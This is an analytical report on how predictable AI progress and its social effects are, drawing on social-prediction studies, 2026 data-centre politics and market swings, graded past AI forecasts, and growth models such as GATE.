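Early chance events can have lasting effects when success leads to more success. A simple model is a bag with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls gradually settles, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 100 draws, they can typically predict the final share to within about five percentage points by counting the balls.

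Many forecasts of new technology face the same difficulty. The planners who foresaw the shopping mall in the 1940s could work from early results, such as cars and suburbs, that H. G. Wells did not have in 1902.

Early legal choices can last and influence later ones. In 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold for AI models at 10^26 operations of training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but laws in California and New York still use the same number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects fast technical progress to force many consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. A forecaster would have to predict the early decisions correctly to have much chance of predicting the later ones.

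### Two tests of social prediction

Two large studies tested how much better data and methods can help with predictions like these. Both measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, using only information available before someone posted it. They collected 852 million tweets by 51 million users from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Information about the link, including its topic and past popularity, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user raised this to nearly 0.2, and the user's past success raised it to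 0.42. In a subset of 183 million tweets with complete data, the best model reached 0.48, and a model using only the user's past success did almost as well.

They then used a simulation to estimate how much perfect information would help. They ran 8 billion cascades of sharing on an artificial network of 7 million users, with a forecaster who knew exactly how catchy each item was and who had posted it first. R² reached 0.93 when all the items were equally catchy, but fell to 0.60 when catchiness varied by only 15% between items, probably because the catchiest items sometimes spread very widely and sometimes hardly at all. In another run, raising the error in the forecaster's estimate of catchiness from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

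The simulation assumes that sharing is partly random, so the limits it finds apply to Twitter only if real users behave that way. The evidence from the tweets is more direct, but it doesn't show whether luck or missing information explains the other half of the variation.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test of predictions about people's lives, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than a real forecast.

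The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. For every outcome, even the two entries that differed most made predictions closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to what actually happened.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each.

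| Prediction | R² | Typical error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| How often users pass on a link (best model) | 0.48 | 28% smaller |
| Grades, material hardship | about 0.2 | 11% smaller |
| Eviction, job loss, job training, grit | about 0.05 | 3% smaller |
| Median of the 484 outcomes | 0.03 | 2% smaller |
| Child's height at fifteen | 0.62 | 38% smaller |

A child's sex and height for age at nine predict later height as well as the best complex model does. Sex alone gives an R² of 0.33, and adding height for age at nine raises it to 0.62. Predictions of household income and of whether the parents were married also had an R² above 0.5. Relative height, income and marriage all tend to persist, so an earlier measurement helps to predict them. Forecasters of superintelligence have no earlier measurement of its effects.

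Researchers still disagree about why the other predictions failed. The sociologist Sara McLanahan, who helped run the Challenge, thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). In *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science*, Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013) use a separate case study to blame methods, arguing that researchers often misjudge which features of social behaviour have predictive power. Poor technique is unlikely to explain the Challenge's results, because the 160 entries were similar, but every team may have lacked the same crucial information. Whether the cause was luck or missing information matters little to a forecaster today unless someone can identify and collect that information.

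### Data centres, votes and share prices in autumn 2026

AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2026, and much of the public had turned against them. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) lists complaints about electricity and water use, higher utility bills and government incentives for developers.

AI shares had already swung for months as investors questioned whether expensive borrowing would slow construction, according to Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026). In October the Nasdaq had its worst day since June, falling 2.58%. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributes the fall to the cost of AI infrastructure.

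On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and supported some form of restriction in all but one. Democrats, who tended to be more sceptical of data centres than Republicans, won both houses of Congress. Shares rose the next day, but the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November.

*Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes some of what happened in between. Meta's president said that building in the United States would get harder and that every large cloud company was considering sites abroad. The analyst Dan Ives, usually optimistic about technology shares, now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on the same day, the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted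 company that rents out AI computing, reached a record.

These events might form a loop in which spending provokes votes, votes lower share prices, and lower share prices cut off the money for more spending, but the evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Construction turned voters against data centres | Near-uniform results in 41 measures on the subject | Well documented |
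| The votes lowered share prices | Press reports and analysts' notes from the day, but shares rose first | Probable |
| Falling shares made borrowing more expensive | CoreWeave's insurance costs rose on the same day | Unclear, since both could reflect the same news |
| New limits and expensive loans will reduce construction | Analysts' forecasts | Conjecture |
| Less construction will slow AI progress | None so far | Conjecture |

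The analysts forecast different things. Ives expected that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned in the United States would never open. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity expected to open in 2028.

Even the larger figure would barely change the capability trend on its own. If data-centre capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in 2028, at the recent rate of investment, losing 30% of that year's additions would leave total capacity 18% lower at the end of the year, a delay of less than three months. The calculation leaves out how lenders would react to the delay and whether voters elsewhere would demand the same limits. Strong reactions could make the delay much longer.

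The Nasdaq's next sharp fall, of 2.4% on 4 December, had other causes: reports of weak revenue at OpenAI and a delay in the accounts of the chipmaker Nvidia. Shares in Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. The index closed at 24,187, within 1% of its close on 5 November.

In September, a forecaster could have known the date of the election, the wording of many of the measures and the size of the companies' debts. That was enough to predict trouble for AI shares, as some investors did, but not to predict that investors would welcome the result one day and panic the next.

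### A century in a decade, or another internet

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. Worldwide research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, overall research effort will grow at closer to AI's rate.

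The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI's effects may be profound but comparable with those of earlier general technologies such as electricity or the internet, and slow enough for societies to adapt. AI methods can improve quickly, but useful products take longer to develop, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades.

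Amdahl's law shows how much the dispute depends on bottlenecks. If the steps of research must happen in sequence, and AI makes some of them a hundred times faster, it has to accelerate 91% of the work to make research ten times faster overall. That seems possible in mathematics but much less likely in drug development, where trials take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven in this way, but they can also reply, as Amodei does for biology, that many projects can run in parallel.

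Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse consider them a danger because decisions will not keep up with events. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine that the past century's technology had arrived on schedule but that people had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Whether AI's effects arrive slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or quickly, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, probably depends on whether a particular use needs anyone's permission. Regulators must approve a new medicine and doctors must prescribe it before it helps patients, while a criminal who uses AI to break into a computer network needs no approval. Some benefits could therefore arrive slowly and some harms quickly, which would be worse than if either forecast were right about everything. There are exceptions, since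 people can benefit from a chatbot's advice without permission, and many weapons still have to be made in a factory.

Recent evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI's flat revenue and the votes against data centres are the sort of friction that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before fits the other view better, though it concerns research inside an AI company, where adoption faces the fewest obstacles.

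MacAskill and Moorhouse list nine kinds of challenge that rapid progress could bring, from new weapons to the legal status of digital minds, and then add a tenth category, "unknown unknowns". Nobody can give a probability to a problem nobody has thought of, but the possibility of such problems is a good reason to doubt any estimate of AI's total effect that only adds up the known items. A careful list of future dangers written in 1925 could have included atomic bombs, which Wells had put in a novel in 1914, but it is unlikely to have included social media. Such gaps matter more when progress is faster. At the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have years to notice each new problem and respond, but if a century of progress took a decade, several could arrive in the same year.

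### What averages out

Many of these surprises cancel out across a whole population. No team in the Fragile Families Challenge could reliably predict which carers would lose their jobs, but the overall rate of job loss may still be predictable. An earlier Twitter study cited by Martin and colleagues had an R² of 0.34 for single cascades, but its predictions closely matched the actual sizes on average, with an R² of 0.98.

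Averaging works well only if the individual surprises are independent. Suppose each of N people has a 10% chance of losing their job in a year. The typical error in forecasting the overall rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N))

where ρ is the correlation between any two people's fortunes.

| Number of people | Typical error if independent (ρ = 0) | With a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 4.2 points |
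| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 million | 0.03 points | 3.0 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice between two neighbours, stops the error from falling below three percentage points, however many people the forecast covers. Such correlations arise when people respond to the same event, as investors in chips, cloud services and software did on 5 November. AI could create more of them if millions of firms used a model from the same developer, because a single flaw or price rise would affect all the firms at once. But if each firm decides for its own reasons when to start using AI, the differences in timing should largely average out, and forecasters can hope to predict the overall rate of adoption.

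Reactions that oppose a change also make totals easier to predict. If people avoid one another until infections stop rising, each case eventually leads to about one more, whether it would have led to 2.5 or 4 without the reaction. Reactions that reinforce a change make totals harder to predict, as in the bag of coloured balls, where later draws don't cancel the luck of the first few, however many follow.

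Some totals therefore remain predictable even though people affect one another. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) observes that the detailed ups and downs of the stock market are hard to predict, but the effects of a central bank's interest rate changes are partly foreseeable. The size of a total can also be predictable when its changes are not. Economists expected the United States to gain 85,000 jobs in November 2026, but it lost 6,000. They got the direction of the change wrong, but their error was only about 0.06% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs.

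Forecasters can estimate how thousands of households will respond to higher electricity bills because individual differences tend to average out. This doesn't work for a decision that only a few people make. For example, the governor-elect of Texas, where companies plan to build many of the new data centres, campaigned on an immediate moratorium on building more. Whether it takes effect depends on the governor, the legislature and perhaps a few judges.

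## How earlier forecasts turned out

Well over a hundred dated predictions have now been graded, and the results only partly support the idea that first-order forecasts are the reliable ones. That idea implies that past predictions of compute and benchmark scores should have been more accurate than past predictions of how people would respond to AI. The graded predictions fall into four kinds: inputs such as compute, capabilities such as test scores, direct effects such as revenue, and interactions, in which people, companies or AI systems react to one another. Several of the worst errors were in predictions of inputs and capabilities.

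### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. The last column of the table shows the expected change as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower is an underestimate.

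| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
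| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 660% |

Respondents predicted benchmark scores well, with two nearly exact forecasts, two that were too low and one that was too high. They greatly underestimated revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

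The blog Planned Obsolescence's forecasts for the same survey were wrong in the same way. Its benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, and its revenue forecast was much too low. People usually expect forecasters to make the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

Forecasts of public concern, which depends on how people react to AI, had by far the largest relative error. The measure is crude, because someone can be very worried about AI and still name the economy as the top problem. Data centres became a major issue in the American elections a year later, so some of these respondents may have been right that concern would grow but expected it too soon.

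Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for biological and similar weapons, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Nobody could grade the forecast for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

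These respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines sooner were about as accurate over the year as those who expected them later.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people for longer-term forecasts. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress.

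| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur, but only if the results were independent. One general improvement in language models produced all four, so the superforecasters' record on AI is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. A forecaster who misjudges the overall pace of AI can expect to be wrong in the same direction on every benchmark.

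The participants made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times that amount, and the median expert 60 times. Costs and installed capacity are among the clearest examples of first-order effects, but these forecasts were much worse than the ones for AI benchmarks a year ahead.

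Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

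### Two scenarios by one author

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) graded 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 through 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
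| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The grades are rough because Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo's predictions about inputs included one of the best, that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10^25 operations, and one of the worst, that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024. None of the new factories that opened could make the most advanced chips. Spicer's impression was that the technical claims did better than the social ones, and that the essay was too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

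Kokotajlo reviewed his essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, which led him from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents. He got the sequence right and the timing roughly right, but he underestimated adoption. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and he now counts billions.

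Kokotajlo's most elaborate prediction about how AI would interact with society did not come true. In his story, AI makes propaganda and censorship cheap and effective, people retreat to platforms that suit their politics, and by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. Kokotajlo thinks he may have gone wrong by extrapolating from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies seemed to favour the left in their moderation. They later did this less, and some came to favour the right. He did better in predicting American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

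"AI 2027", the scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, contains more numbers. The AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
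| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group estimated that the same events would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

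One of the scenario's interaction forecasts was that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In February, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was behind schedule, but the forecast looks better now because METR's October findings imply a speedup of about 1.6-fold at Anthropic. Although the two measures are not the same, this forecast of a feedback loop was within about 20% after 20 months, which is more accurate than most of the tournament's benchmark forecasts.

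The authors' dates have moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he now thought, based on a measured trend, that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about what the trend means, and he made it because a new model had impressed him.

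Kokotajlo considers "AI 2027" more speculative than the 2021 essay was when he wrote it. The essay described ordinary progress and its effects on society. "AI 2027" does that for about two years, then continues into the intelligence explosion that made the scenario famous. All the grades so far are for the ordinary part, and a good score there is little evidence that the rest is accurate.

### One wrong number in Bio Anchors

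Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was almost entirely a first-order forecast. It used comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It then extended trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford that much computation, and its median estimate was around 2050.

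Most forecasters who expect today's methods to reach human level now give earlier dates than Bio Anchors did, mainly because they estimate faster progress in algorithms. Bio Anchors assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Current estimates are that it falls by a factor of three to six every year.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this one number matters. Suppose the target needs 10^11 times the effective compute of 2020, while computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years and spending doubles every two. If algorithmic efficiency doubles a times a year, then

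years needed = log₂(10¹¹)/(0.4 + 0.5 + a)

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Doublings a year (a) | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Bio Anchors) | 0.4 | 28 | 2048 |
| 1.7 times (the study available in 2020) | 0.75 | 22 | 2042 |
| 3 times | 1.58 | 15 | 2035 |
| 6 times | 2.58 | 10 | 2030 |

The calculation uses an invented target and leaves out an early jump in spending that Bio Anchors expected, but the wrong rate of algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 13 to 18 years. When Cotra chose that rate, only one study had tried to measure algorithmic progress, and it covered image recognition. She rounded its result down. The unrounded result would have given 2042 in this calculation, which is still late.

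The lack of data on algorithms is enough to explain the error. A less charitable explanation is that the date reflected what sounded reasonable in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted another part of the model if she had used a higher rate for algorithms. In 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, and said that most of the change came from further thought and discussion, not from events. This shows that a sensible version of the model could have produced an earlier date in other ways. But anyone can raise the same suspicion about any forecast.

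Nobody can yet say the predicted date is wrong, because AI that meets the usual definitions of human level has not arrived. So far, the forecast has been wrong about an input, and inputs are usually what forecasters trust most.

### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters were much further off about the mathematical results of 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. OpenAI released a solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable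 code, and independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Millennium Prize Problem solved, by anyone | September 2031 | About November 2025 | September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis resolved | 2040s | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis resolved | 2050 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis resolved | 2035 | Mid-November 2026 | November 2026 |

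Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, made the 2050 forecast, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. The others are medians from the forecasting site Metaculus, the first shown alongside isinlor's question *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). Because many Metaculus users do not update their forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026 (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

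Experts did no better when surveyed directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 specialists. Their median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and about a 20% chance by 2030. A group of superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030. The question's wording explains some of this caution. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication, so a "yes" by 2030 required a published proof by about 2028.

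In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, who gave a 40% chance for 2030. Mayland's main reason was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, though OpenAI solved one first. Discounting his remark made forecasts worse, although forecasters have good reason to discount what executives say about their own products.

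In the survey of 421 people, the same year's forecasts for FrontierMath were off by less than one percentage point. Like the question about solving an open problem, this one concerns AI's ability in mathematics and doesn't require predicting how society will react. But forecasters could extend a series of earlier FrontierMath scores, which they can't do for an open problem because its score stays at zero until someone solves it.

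Forecasters had warning signs. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, but six weeks later the median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was still nine years away. After the proof, a prediction market on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

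Some people responded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than it looked. Nate Soares accepted this, but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might also turn out to be easier than expected. Whether people underrated the AI or overrated the problem's difficulty, Metaculus users had made a first-order forecast about a capability only four months earlier, and it was wrong by at least a decade.

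### Older forecasts of technology

Long-range forecasts have also been more accurate where technology improved steadily. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. He linked this success to the long, steady improvement of the underlying components.

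Spicer graded Kokotajlo's predictions on a scale that the research group Arb had used for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, from 0 for a wrong prediction to 2 for a right one. Asimov averaged 0.82 and Kokotajlo 1.43. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo at most about three, so the scores can't show which of them was the better forecaster.

### The four kinds compared

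| Kind of forecast | Better forecasts | Worse forecasts | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute in "AI 2027"; the largest training run of 2024 | Algorithms in Bio Anchors; new chip factories | Software too slow, construction too fast |
| Capabilities | RE-Bench and FrontierMath a year ahead | The Riemann hypothesis; the Mathematical Olympiad | Too low or too late |
| Direct effects | OpenAI's revenue in "AI 2027" | Revenue in the 2025 survey; chatbot users | Too low |
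| Interactions | AI speeding up AI research; chip export controls | Separate political internets; public concern | No consistent direction |

First-order forecasts made less serious errors, though they were not always more accurate. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI scores, revenue and compute would rise, and mainly misjudged how fast. Some of the predicted interactions never happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay, "Situational Awareness", also wrongly predicted that AI models anyone can download would decline. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates this as the only clear error among eight major predictions, with three on track and the other four still open or too early to grade.

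The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has the largest set of graded predictions, 69 since 2018. It counts 33 as right and 13 as partly right, which gives a score of 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. Its forecasts of research scored 63%, while its forecasts of geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. This gap is only weak evidence for the premise, because the two low-scoring topics had just four predictions each. If one miss in each topic had been a hit, both would have scored 63%. Forecasts of policy, which also depend on how governments react, scored 67%.

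Many of the predictions that the review got wrong were just too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. The review marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A prediction that comes true a few years late is still valuable to someone planning a factory, though it is useless to someone who has to act within the year.

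Interaction forecasts are probably graded more leniently than the others because they are vaguer. A benchmark score of 74.5% clearly misses a forecast of 85%, but it is much harder to say whether "the hype is building", one of the statements that Spicer graded, is false. For the same year of "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project gave the scenario 65% on its numbers but found most of its descriptions on pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, sees many parallels between the scenario and real events but finds a story hard to score because nobody can count how many of its details were right. Forecasters also often grade their own forecasts, as with "AI 2027" and the State of AI Report.

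Famous forecasts are also a selected sample, because people keep reading the ones that turned out well. If 200 people had published five-year stories about AI in 2021, each with a 2% chance of looking impressive through luck alone, there would be a 98% chance that at least one looked impressive. Nobody knows how many such stories there were. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's essay might take it for a slightly garbled history, and it is hard to get so many separate details right by luck. The survey and the tournament avoid this selection problem by counting everyone who took part, and their results are less impressive.

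Hardly any of the graded forecasts concern AI above the human level. The clearest cases are the mathematical results, which forecasters predicted worse than almost anything else. A forecaster's record on near-term questions may not help much in judging their long-term forecasts. In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

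## Methods that model the interactions

Most of the graded interaction forecasts began as informal judgements about how AI and politics would affect each other. Several methods state the interaction explicitly in a form that other people can check, such as an equation, a conditional question, a table of probabilities or a story.

### GATE, a model of AI and the economy

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

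1. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. People, digital workers and capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

The user sets inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly and the computation needed to automate every task. The computer then searches for the path of spending that gives households the most valuable consumption over time, as if one benevolent planner ran the economy. The outputs are yearly figures for growth, investment and automation. The user can also cap the size of training runs or tax hardware, then compare the results.

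Much depends on how badly the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. In the standard economic formula, the combined output of all labour is multiplied by

(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how well one task can substitute for another. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, substitution becomes impossible and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. GATE's default is −0.65.

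| Share of tasks automated | Most that labour output can grow, no substitution | With GATE's default ρ | With the default ρ, if displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 346 times | 35 times |

Some substitution therefore greatly weakens the bottleneck. If capital keeps pace, a 2.5-fold gain equals about five years of growth at 20% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. This surprised them even though they had worked on the model.

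The default run is far from reality. In it, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Users can make the results less extreme by switching on three additions, which assume that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers don't find other work. The first two cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

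Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model's investment and the real figure as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally be evidence that the model leaves out how companies raise money. The planner in GATE can draw on the whole economy's savings without having to persuade lenders, as companies do. In autumn 2026, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record at a small fraction of the model's level of spending. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They also point out that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable risks building in the answer the modelers wanted.

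GATE has no competing companies, so it can't represent a developer rushing a release because of a rival. It has no wages, prices or interest rates, no shortage of training data and no technical progress outside AI. It also covers little about AI beyond the human level. Training in the model only increases the share of human tasks that AI can do, so spending on it drops to zero once AI can do them all. GATE also can't represent a fast software-only feedback loop, in which r determines whether progress diverges, unless the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000% a year. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that depend on the user's assumptions, and considers the model more useful for general patterns than for numbers.

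### Combining several models

Genewein and colleagues propose using many models at once. Forecasters would choose a few measurable quantities, such as the cost of computation and AI's output in particular industries, and build different models of how these affect one another. They would then weight the models, simulate them all, and revise the weights as data arrived.

One simple way to revise the weights is to multiply each model's weight by the probability it assigned to the outcome, then rescale the weights to sum to 100%. In this invented example, three models start with equal weights and forecast whether world growth will exceed 10% in any year before 2040.

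| Model | Probability given to this year's data | New weight | Forecast of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Y | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Z | 15% | 30% | 5% |

The combined forecast falls from 35% to about 22%, mainly because model X predicted poorly. Updating the weights in this way works only if the models make different predictions about data that arrive early. Two models of the software feedback loop, one with r at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, make similar predictions for the first year, so their weights would hardly change until the loop was well under way.

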